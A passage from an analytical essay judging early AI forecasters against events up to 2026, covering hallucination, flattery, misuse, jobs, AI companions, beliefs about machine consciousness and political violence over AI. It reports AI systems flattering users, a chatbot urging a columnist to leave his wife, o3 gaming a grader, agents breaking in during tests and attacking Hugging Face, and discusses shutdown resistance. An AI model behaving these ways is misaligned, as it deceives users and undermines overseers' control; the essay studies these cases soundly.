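These writers did not expect machines to learn human concepts from ordinary text, so they worried about how to express "good" or "happy" in terms a machine could use. Yudkowsky called this the real problem, "one of communication". Language models have largely solved the part that involves understanding a request. Some of his defenders reply that he always expected a superintelligence to know what people want and not care. His essay contains both ideas, since its argument about counting concepts suggests that a machine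 would struggle to learn what we mean, while its argument about permanent smiles assumes that the machine has already learned it.

Bostrom came closer in 2003 when he suggested asking a superintelligence to work out what a request really meant, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. People now do this every day with systems far short of superintelligence. Because these systems learned from text, investigators in 2026 also had a written record of their reasoning in more or less readable English, a possibility missing from all of these arguments.

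These writers also did not foresee that AI systems would confidently make up facts. Omohundro and Yudkowsky mostly imagined machines with accurate beliefs and the wrong goals. A language model can misinform a user even when its makers and the user both want the truth. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. A model trained to continue text learns to produce plausible citations whether or not the cases exist, and many tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance. Bostrom did write that artificial minds might make mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make", but he did not say which mistakes.

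Yudkowsky partly foresaw that AI systems would flatter people. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness for the machine. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" He was right that a system rewarded for approval may pursue approval itself. But he expected such a system to seem well behaved until it became superintelligent, and flattery appeared in chatbots that were far from superintelligent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it praised users too readily. It helped that the fault appeared early, because users noticed it and complained while the company could still easily undo the change.

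Futurist writers also partly foresaw misuse by people. Joy feared that small groups would use new technology for mass destruction, and Bostrom warned that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves. Neither described criminals renting an ordinary commercial product. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. In these cases the AI was doing roughly what its user asked, so matching its goal more closely to its instructions would not have helped.

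### Are the warnings too vague to be wrong?

A sceptic can say that anyone who predicts trouble from a new technology will eventually be right. Omohundro's weak claim, that drives could emerge, is compatible with almost any outcome. His strong claim applies only to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and he never said how powerful that is, so his supporters can count any agent that gathers resources as a success and say that any agent that doesn't was not powerful enough. Readers in 2026 can also pick from decades of warnings the one that best fits the latest incident. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests that asked the agents to hack, and OpenAI's test included tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

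The better warnings are conditional predictions that give a mechanism as well as an outcome, so an experimenter can change one part of the mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Højmark and colleagues changed only what a model believed about its grader's preferences. If the late version of o3 had broken its promise equally often under both beliefs, that would have been good evidence against the idea that it was trying to satisfy the grader.

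The other predictions can face similar tests.

| Writer | Condition | Predicted result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | The goal reaches beyond the current task, and the system can act in the world | It avoids shutdown | It accepts shutdown even when it could easily prevent it and would lose its goal |
| Bostrom | The system has one explicit top goal | It resists changes to that goal | It lets people replace the goal |
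| Yudkowsky | Two targets agree in training and later separate | It may follow the unintended one | It reliably follows the intended one |
| Vinge | Strict rules make a system less able than its rivals | The unrestricted system wins | Customers and armies keep choosing the restricted one |

The sceptic is right that Omohundro's prediction can't be falsified without a threshold for how capable an agent must be. An experimenter could set one, for instance by testing only agents that can already finish a day's work, and then vary how far into the future their goals extend. If the reasoning about trade-offs is right, agents with longer-term goals should resist shutdown more.

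None of these tests would settle whether misaligned AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky still argues that it could, in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about how hard alignment is. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity, since none of the agents involved was trying to defeat anyone.

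## How did they expect people to react?

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to lose work to machines, grow attached to them, come to believe they were conscious, and disagree about whether to welcome them. By the end of 2026 all of this was happening to some degree, though often for reasons the three had not given. Their predictions about people are harder to check than their predictions about devices, because Vinge put no dates on his and there is no agreed test for whether an idea has become "commonplace".

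### Work

Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" as the singularity approached. By 1993, software for algebra and engineering drawing had already taken over much routine work, and he thought productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He expected the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" to finally come true.

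The economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in 1930. He meant the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought it would be temporary. Vinge's word "true" suggests he meant a lasting version, in which new jobs never make up for the ones lost.

Moravec expected everybody to stop working. In a 1990s interview, now in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he argued that industry already creates the wealth that supports retired people, so people can retire earlier as industry becomes more efficient. Once machines do everything, he reasoned, retirement can start at birth. "We'll levy a tax on corporations," he said, and the money would go to everyone as a lifelong pension. A notice of his book *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) said this could happen "as early as 2050". It also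 reported his warning that robots might surpass people so far that we end up like pets, or animals in a nature reserve.

Kurzweil's first book was more cautious. According to a summary on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, he expected people to keep the jobs that involve teaching, selling, strategic decisions and innovation. By 1999 he was predicting that software would do most teaching within twenty years.

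Three studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether any of this has begun. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, using American payroll records, they put the gap at 13 per cent. They also found then that employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable, and that the losses were mainly in jobs where AI tends to do the work instead of helping someone do it.

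The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian finding is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young people suffer first in any slowdown. An ordinary slowdown would not explain why occupations exposed to AI did worse than others in the United States and France, but some of that gap could come from software companies cutting back after hiring heavily in 2021 and 2022. AI probably caused part of the fall in hiring, but nobody has found the lasting drop in total employment that Vinge's phrase implies.

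Vinge's idea of a shrinking elite of workers fits the American data in one way, since experienced workers have kept their jobs while beginners struggle to get hired. His idea that machines would take over low-level jobs before high-level ones fits badly, because AI was solving famous problems in mathematics before any robot could do a hotel cleaner's job.

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than people, so he pictured employers choosing between a robot and a person for a whole job. Employers today mostly buy AI to do particular tasks. A job can lose many of its tasks without disappearing, and a firm may respond by hiring one fewer trainee, so researchers have to look for AI's effect on employment in hiring records.

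Moravec's date for mass retirement is still 24 years away. OpenResearch, an American research group, ran a small test of how people might respond to payments like the pension he described. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. In 2024 it reported that those who received $1,000 worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. The payments were too small and too brief for anyone to retire on, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a lifelong pension.

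### Companions, teachers and lovers

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" and would use them as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. In May 2019, a sceptical blogger wrote in *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* that this wasn't happening. The nearest thing the blogger could think of was choosing one of five written replies to a video game character.

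A few people had begun such relationships. Microsoft had been running XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for emotional conversation, since 2014. The companion app Replika opened to the public in 2017, and in 2018 a man in Tokyo, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding with a hologram of a cartoon singer. A lenient judge could count the prediction as correct because of the word "beginning". But most people had never heard of such relationships, and they became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The large surveys that document them date from 2025, about six years after Kurzweil's date.

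Estimates of how common they are depend on the survey question. The table compares surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, the polling partnership AP-NORC, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology.

| Survey | Group | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers | Having ever used an AI companion | 72% |
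| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers | Using one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Wheatley Institute, 2025 | Adults | Having chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner | 19% |
| AP-NORC, 2025 | Adults | Using AI for companionship | 16% |
| Pew, 2026 | Teenagers | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |

More adults reported having a romantic chat with AI than using it for companionship. The two surveys had different samples, but many people probably also tried a romantic chatbot out of curiosity and didn't think of it as a companion. The 72 per cent likewise includes anyone who tried an AI companion once.

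Usage records suggest that relationships are a small part of what people use general chatbots for. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, who included economists and OpenAI staff, sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. They classed 1.9 per cent as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 per cent as games and role play. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so the 1.9 per cent amounts to about 340 million a week. Many of those messages must have asked for advice about other people, though, and the study did not cover apps made for companionship.

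Some attachments are strong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

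Kurzweil was right that people would form these attachments but seems to have misjudged what it would take. His predictions for 2009, which the blogger Charles Johnson reprinted in *Claim Chowder* (Rad Geek People's Daily, 2009), included software assistants with animated faces and life stories. One popular assistant, Maggie, would claim to be a waitress in a Harvard Square café. He also thought intimacy at a distance would need touch. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil described five patent applications he had filed for a system in which each partner has a mannequin, sees through the eyes of the other partner's mannequin and feels through its limbs.

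Typed text turned out to be enough, and there was evidence for this long before Kurzweil wrote. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

The rest of Kurzweil's list has had mixed results. "Teachers" has come true in a loose sense, since 54 per cent of teenagers in Pew's 2026 survey had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. "Caretakers" has held up worst, because looking after someone requires physical work. Paro, a robotic seal that responds to stroking, has been used in care homes since the 2000s. It comforts people but cannot wash or feed them.

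### Belief in machine minds

In 1999 Kurzweil told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that machines would claim to be conscious and even to have spiritual experiences, and that their behaviour would make these claims "very convincing and compelling". He declined to say whether the claims would be true, because he found contradictions in every philosophical position, but he predicted that "we'll settle it politically".

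In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected "serious speculation" about machine sentience by 2009. He expected people to discuss machines' experiences seriously by 2019, though machine rights would not yet be a mainstream issue, and to largely accept machines' claims to be conscious by 2029. The discussion he predicted for 2019 came about three years late. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him, and newspapers around the world discussed the question.

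Surveys since then give very different figures for how many people believe it:

- In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, one American adult in five said that some existing AI systems were sentient.
- Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100, and 67 per cent chose something above the minimum.
- In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs international surveys, found that more than a third of respondents had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

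These results are compatible, because a person can give ChatGPT a 5 out of 100, feel for a moment that it understands, and still answer "no" when asked whether it is sentient. The first survey is closest to Kurzweil's wording. If "largely accept" means more than half, the share of believers would have to rise from 20 per cent to over 50 per cent by 2029 for his prediction to come true.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more thought it more likely to be conscious. This is what we would expect if Kurzweil was right that a machine's behaviour would convince people it was conscious. But the study surveyed people only once, so we can't rule out that people who already think ChatGPT might be conscious enjoy it more and therefore use it more.

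AI researchers are not much more sceptical than the public about whether future AI will have subjective experience. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for the chance that such AI would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 1 per cent from researchers and 5 per cent from the public for 2024, 25 and 30 per cent for 2034, and 70 and 60 per cent for 2100.

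Kurzweil did not foresee how much control companies would have over what their machines claim. People often write about their feelings, so a language model can easily describe itself in similar terms, and its developers decide which of these descriptions to encourage. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

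Early versions of ChatGPT routinely told users that, as language models, they had no feelings. OpenAI now instructs its models, in published rules, not to make confident claims either way about whether they are conscious. Anthropic decided in 2024 not to train Claude to deny being sentient, and it said it was uncertain whether Claude has moral status in a January 2026 document describing Claude's intended character. A company that sells romantic AI companions has a commercial reason to let its product profess love.

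A developer can train the same network to say that it is conscious or that it isn't, so either statement is equally weak evidence. Kurzweil imagined people weighing up the testimony of machines, but a company has chosen most of the testimony they hear.

### Public mood

Vinge predicted that "for a while yet, the general critics of machine sapience will have good press." He thought they would deserve it at first, since it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain. He did not say how long "a while" would last, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's speed in the following decade, but the critics continued to get good press. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became sceptics' best-known phrase. In June 2025 newspapers widely reported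 *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers which argued that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on hard puzzles.

Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster and faster, until even the most radical "quickly become commonplace". When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he admitted that his own imagination might be fading with age. The idea in his essay took much longer. The prospect of superhuman AI became an ordinary subject of political conversation around 2023, thirty years after he described it and 58 years after Good did. It then spread very quickly. Six months after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A product that anyone could try did more to spread the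 idea than any general speeding up of culture.

Kurzweil predicted "a growing neo-Luddite movement" by 2009, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He expected it to grow because jobs would demand more and more skill, but to have little influence because technology would make people prosperous. The press was already reporting on such a movement when he wrote. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale, quoted by the Pew Research Center, noted that *Newsweek* and *Wired* had both announced the return of the Luddites in 1996. Sale also claimed that surveys showed more than half of Americans felt frightened and threatened by technology.

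In 2010 Kurzweil marked both halves of the prediction correct. His evidence for the neo-Luddite movement included European opposition to genetically modified crops and Nicholas Carr, who had asked in an article whether Google was making people stupid. Neither example has much to do with jobs demanding more skill. A reader of the LessWrong post *Disappointment in the Future* also thought Kurzweil was "very right" about the neo-Luddites.

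The best repeated poll on AI itself shows Americans becoming more worried. Since 2021, Pew has asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Almost all of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and the share of people who were worried then levelled off at about half. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 46 per cent of registered voters had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones.

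People used AI more over the same period. The share of American adults who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34 per cent, and by late 2026 more than a billion people worldwide were using AI. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66 per cent of the 48,000 people surveyed across 47 countries used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen while use had risen.

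Many people in 2026 both use AI and criticise it, which none of the three writers described. They imagined enthusiasts on one side and opponents on the other. In Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, yet 73 per cent were willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday activities. Kurzweil was right that worry would not stop people from using the technology, though the organised campaigns against AI need to be considered separately.

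His explanation, that prosperity limits opposition, is less convincing, because people also have fears about AI that higher incomes don't address. Most Americans did worry about work in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, with 71 per cent concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The employment studies don't yet justify nearly that much concern. But in Pew's survey, half also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53 per cent thought it would make them worse at thinking creatively.

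Kurzweil also wrote in 2010 that the anti-technology movement was stronger in Europe than in Asia or the United States. On AI at least, he was right about part of Asia but wrong about the United States. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, Americans were among the most worried about AI, level with Italians at 50 per cent, while South Koreans were the least worried, at 16 per cent.

### Why habits were harder to predict than devices

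Remote work shows the difficulty most clearly, because the devices arrived on time. Kurzweil predicted that 2009 would see "a strong trend toward the geographic separation of work groups". He marked this correct in 2010, citing his own work groups and a survey that counted 33.7 million people who worked remotely at least one day a month. About 145 million Americans had jobs at the time. If each of the 33.7 million worked remotely exactly one day a month, that would be just over 1 per cent of all working days.

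People could have worked remotely far more than they did, but the practice grew slowly until governments closed offices in 2020. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that by mid-2023, when nobody had to stay at home any longer, Americans were working from home on 28 per cent of their paid days, about four times the 2019 rate. They attribute the lasting change partly to people being forced to try remote work and finding that it went better than they had expected. By then, people had also bought the equipment, and employers had stopped treating working from home as a sign of laziness.

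A simple model shows how a habit can change so much with hardly any change in the technology. Suppose a worker gains 3 points a day by avoiding the commute, but loses 5 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who are in the office, because of the conversations missed there. Staying at home is worthwhile if

5 × (share of colleagues in the office) < 3.

If everyone else goes in, the worker loses 5 points and gains 3 by staying at home, so the worker goes in too. If 60 per cent of colleagues are already at home, the worker loses only 2 points by staying there, so the worker stays. Going in therefore remains the habit until more than 40 per cent of colleagues are at home, and after that staying at home does. A forecaster in 1999 who knew exactly how fast the internet would become would still not have known that a virus would push people past that point.

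The model leaves out a lot. Schools, for example, had the same software and faced the same emergency, but nearly all of them went back to classrooms because children learned less at home and parents needed somewhere to send them during working hours.

Critics noticed early that many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about what people wanted. Johnson pointed out in Rad Geek People's Daily that plenty of people booked travel online by 2009, but none did it by chatting with an animated agent, because a search site was quicker. He thought programmers could have built such agents with ten years' work, but hardly anyone would have used them. In his view, the bigger surprises were simple tools, such as blogs and Craigslist, that gave people new ways to deal with one another. A commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* likewise attributed Kurzweil's failures mostly to "matters of preference",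 such as people liking keyboards.

Preferences also change, so this kind of criticism can date quickly too. Hundreds of millions of people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. In 2009 people seemed to dislike talking to software, but this was partly because the software was bad. In another comment on the same post, a reader judged that computers becoming people's main means of dealing with the world was the prediction least likely to be true ten years later, because "people like dealing with other people". Lockdowns made it true for several months about ten years later.

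The forecasters were also unusual people who sometimes assumed that others were like them. In 2010 Kurzweil was giving about twenty speeches a year through a system that projected a lifelike image of him onto a distant stage, and he believed he was the only speaker in the world with the equipment in his own office. Someone who enjoys appearing that way may find it hard to imagine that most people would rather travel and appear in person. Experts' views still differ from the public's. Pew found in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

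People's reactions are also harder to predict than chip speeds because companies change the technology in response to them. Microsoft limited the length of its chatbot's conversations because of one alarming newspaper column, and OpenAI brought back a model because its users missed it. To predict how people would feel about AI in 2026, Kurzweil would have had to predict how companies would respond to people's feelings in 2023.

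## Which political divisions did they predict?

De Garis, Vinge and Joy all expected people to disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI. By the end of 2026 that dispute had reached elections and courts, and a few opponents had turned to violence. But people had not divided into the camps de Garis described, and much of the anger was about matters these writers hardly mentioned, such as electricity and children's safety.

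### How de Garis's forecast grew

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) expected that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain, and that within two researchers would know how to use them. World politics would then center on which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference on the question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), an essay he wrote the same year, he named the Cosmists and their opponents, then called "Terras". He already doubted that a ban would come in time, because each military power would fear that the other side was building smarter robot soldiers.

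The fullest version is in a 2001 draft of the book that de Garis published in 2005. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Between 2000 and 2010, researchers and "techno-visionaries" start a debate that most people dismiss as science fiction.
2. Companies sell talking machines that are amusing toys at first, about as clever as small children. Each new model is better, and owners begin to wonder how clever the makers will let them get.
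3. Priests and speakers at local meetings take up the question. National politicians follow once it is popular, and governments appoint advisory boards.
4. As the machines approach human ability, hate groups sabotage the companies. Leading researchers get bodyguards, and fanatics assassinate company heads.
5. A machine does something terrible. A household robot might poison its owners, or a network of artilects might blackmail its programmers. The public demands a limit, and the United Nations tries to ban machines above a set level of intelligence.
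6. Some countries refuse, perhaps including Japan, whose living might depend on robots, and others punish them with embargoes. In time every government becomes Terran, and the Cosmists hide, possibly on an asteroid, disguised as miners.
7. Late in the century the two sides fight a war that kills billions.

The 2008 paper leaves out the asteroid and adds political parties for the three camps. In it, the Terrans stage a coup against a world government, which de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century. The Cosmists have anticipated the coup and fight back.

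De Garis labelled the later steps of the 2001 version as speculation. He said the details did not matter much because he thought many routes led to the same war. But the routes are not really independent, since they all require the two sides to have comparable weapons and to prefer war to compromise. This makes them a weaker answer to the objection that a long story is improbable. De Garis admitted that his story assumes slow progress, and that if AI ran away suddenly the whole debate would become irrelevant.

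### Why he expected a war

As he described them, the two camps' arguments leave little room for compromise. The Cosmists think a single artilect is worth trillions of trillions of people, so they accept the risk that it will exterminate us. The Terrans think no benefit could justify that risk, and that killing a few million Cosmists is better than letting billions of people die. They also think they must strike early, because it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist. The Cosmists foresee this attack, so they arm themselves first.

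The Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone become an artilect. De Garis called this naive, since people would not all change at the same speed. A Terran would also find an artilect that looked human even more frightening than one that didn't.

De Garis sided partly with both main camps, describing himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran. He was building artificial brains while warning that they could lead to billions of deaths. De Garis (2001) argued in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that the work should not be stopped yet, because for about thirty years the machines would be too useful to suppress. He told Vice that he rejected the *Terminator* story of humans against machines because he expected people to become frightened and turn on one another before the machines became really smart.

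### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe us out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the votes were usually near 50/50, or 60/40 either way. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence about the public. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are unusual, and they voted just after hearing de Garis describe the machines with awe. The votes are even weaker evidence that the division would be bitter, because de Garis noticed that most of his listeners were torn, as he was. A vote can split evenly when each person leans only slightly to one side, and a war is likely only if the two sides are fanatical.

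In the 2001 draft, he guessed that fear would bring most people to the Terran side, though he did not base this on the votes. A poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, fits that guess better than it fits the votes. In it, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. However, the institute was campaigning for that position, and "until it is proven safe" is a milder answer than a true Terran would give.

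### The graph of war deaths

De Garis got his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph. It shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The graph has no equation, but it is easy to supply one. If we take 75 million for the Second World War, deaths rose 75-fold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. Another 75-fold rise over the next 130 years gives

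75 million × 75 ≈ 5.6 billion deaths in 2075.

By 2100 the same curve reaches almost 13 billion, which is more people than the United Nations expects to be alive.

The projection for 2075 depends heavily on the graph's first point, which puts deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million. Many historians put them at several million. Starting from 5 million gives 1.1 billion deaths in 2075, a fifth of the original projection. The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. Including it would add a war as deadly as the First World War half a century earlier, and the rise would no longer be smooth. De Garis also changed his estimate of how many people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, from about 200 million in 2001 to about 300 million in 2008.

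The curve also fits badly after 1945. It implies that a major war in 2000 would have killed about 470 million people, but no war since 1945 has killed more than several million. These wars may not count as major wars in his sense, but then the graph shows only how deadly a major war would be, not whether one will happen. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found in 2018 that the sizes of wars between states since 1823 fit a process that has not changed over time, in which enormous wars are rare and unpredictable. His finding does not support a rising trend, though it is not reassuring about the future.

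Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. De Garis's death toll in the billions is therefore plausible, though his graph is a poor argument for it. Neither the graph nor the nuclear estimate gives any reason to think that a quarrel about AI would cause such a war.

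### What can be judged now

De Garis expected the war in the second half of this century, so only the early steps of his forecast can be checked now.

| Step | When he expected it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists debate the issue | 2000 to 2010 | Happened, in small circles |
| The debate is "on everyone's mind" | Within a few years of 2001 | Happened around 2023 |
| Talking machines improve from toys to something impressive | From about 2010 | Happened, mostly after 2022 |
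| Politicians take it up and appoint advisers | After the public does | Happened |
| Parties form around the question | As machines approach human ability | Has not happened |
| Sabotage and assassinations | As machines approach human ability | A few attacks, with one alleged attempt on a company head |
| A ban on machines above a set intelligence | After a disaster, possibly before 2050 | Campaigners want one |
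| Coup and war | Second half of the century | Too early to judge |

His second step has held up best. ChatGPT's early users shared its silliest mistakes, and within a few years people were using far better versions for paid work. He was also right that researchers would be among the first to warn of the danger and that most politicians would wait. But his date for the public joining in was about twenty years too early. The violence also began sooner than he seems to have expected, since in 2001 he thought near-human AI was decades away.

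### Attacks on companies, staff and officials

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Police later searched for a young woman they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). In July, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) mentioned new details about the defendant's mental health, which make it harder to treat the attack as purely political.

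Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed". The man said he had come to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues report several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and say that executives across the industry were reconsidering their personal security.

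In September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, adds that vandals damaged an AI company's building nearby.

De Garis did not foresee that local officials would become targets. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes death threats and shootings aimed at American officials who supported data centres. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a project planned for her town. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that police have also arrested residents at such meetings.

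These events resemble de Garis's fourth step, but most of them probably have a different cause. He thought people would attack because they feared machines would replace humans as the dominant species. Opponents of a data centre may be worried about noise, water or electricity prices, and may think AI is overrated. The attack on Altman's home fits de Garis's explanation better, since prosecutors say the manifesto also discussed human extinction.

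De Garis's prediction of some violence was not very bold, because it extended an existing pattern. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology. One of the injured was David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale.

It is uncertain whether the attacks will multiply. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, considers how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. De Garis's Cosmists and Vinge describe it that way, as do many people who sell AI.

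### Parties and campaign money

No important party in any large country has formed over whether to build superintelligence. In the United States, both main parties are divided over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump, a Republican, ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was proposing new ones. The same month Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, called for a halt to building data centres.

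The parties may still come to disagree more about AI. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried the result would slow data centre construction. But this disagreement is about how fast to build and on what terms, and voters can take either side without thinking about artilects.

De Garis came closer when he wrote that so much of the world economy would depend on intelligent machines that most of its politics would be "tied up in supporting it". In August 2025, the political fund Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates from both parties who oppose strict AI rules, especially rules that differ from state to state.

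Money on the other side also comes partly from the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, one from each party, lead the wider effort. De Garis's scheme has no obvious place for a company that builds the most capable AI it can and pays for campaigns to regulate it. The nearest match is de Garis himself, who presented his divided loyalties as a painful contradiction. Such divided loyalties have since become common among people who run AI companies.

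### Who is a Terran now?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice. They are the closest thing to a Terran movement, and de Garis was right that the issue could cut across older loyalties. But the statement calls for a conditional ban, whereas his Terrans want the machines never to exist.

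On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. De Garis had expected a serious incident to bring demands for a worldwide ban, but this one led first to a claim that a company had broken state law.

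People who fit his description of Cosmists are rare. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that we should prepare for AI to succeed us rather than resist it, and a loose online movement called effective accelerationism wants AI to advance as fast as possible. But AI companies promise cures and prosperity for people, and no candidate could expect to win votes by proposing that something better replace voters' grandchildren. Cyborgs have not formed a political camp. A small number of paralysed patients control computers through brain implants, and hardly anybody objects.

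### Could a law stop it?

Vinge argued that a ban on advanced AI would only let a rival build it first, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

No major country has banned the development of more capable AI, so this argument remains untested. Opponents of regulation often make the same argument, usually with China as the rival. The argument is strongest when only one country restricts AI. If every government were afraid of advanced AI, each would have a reason to accept limits as long as it could check that the others were keeping to them.

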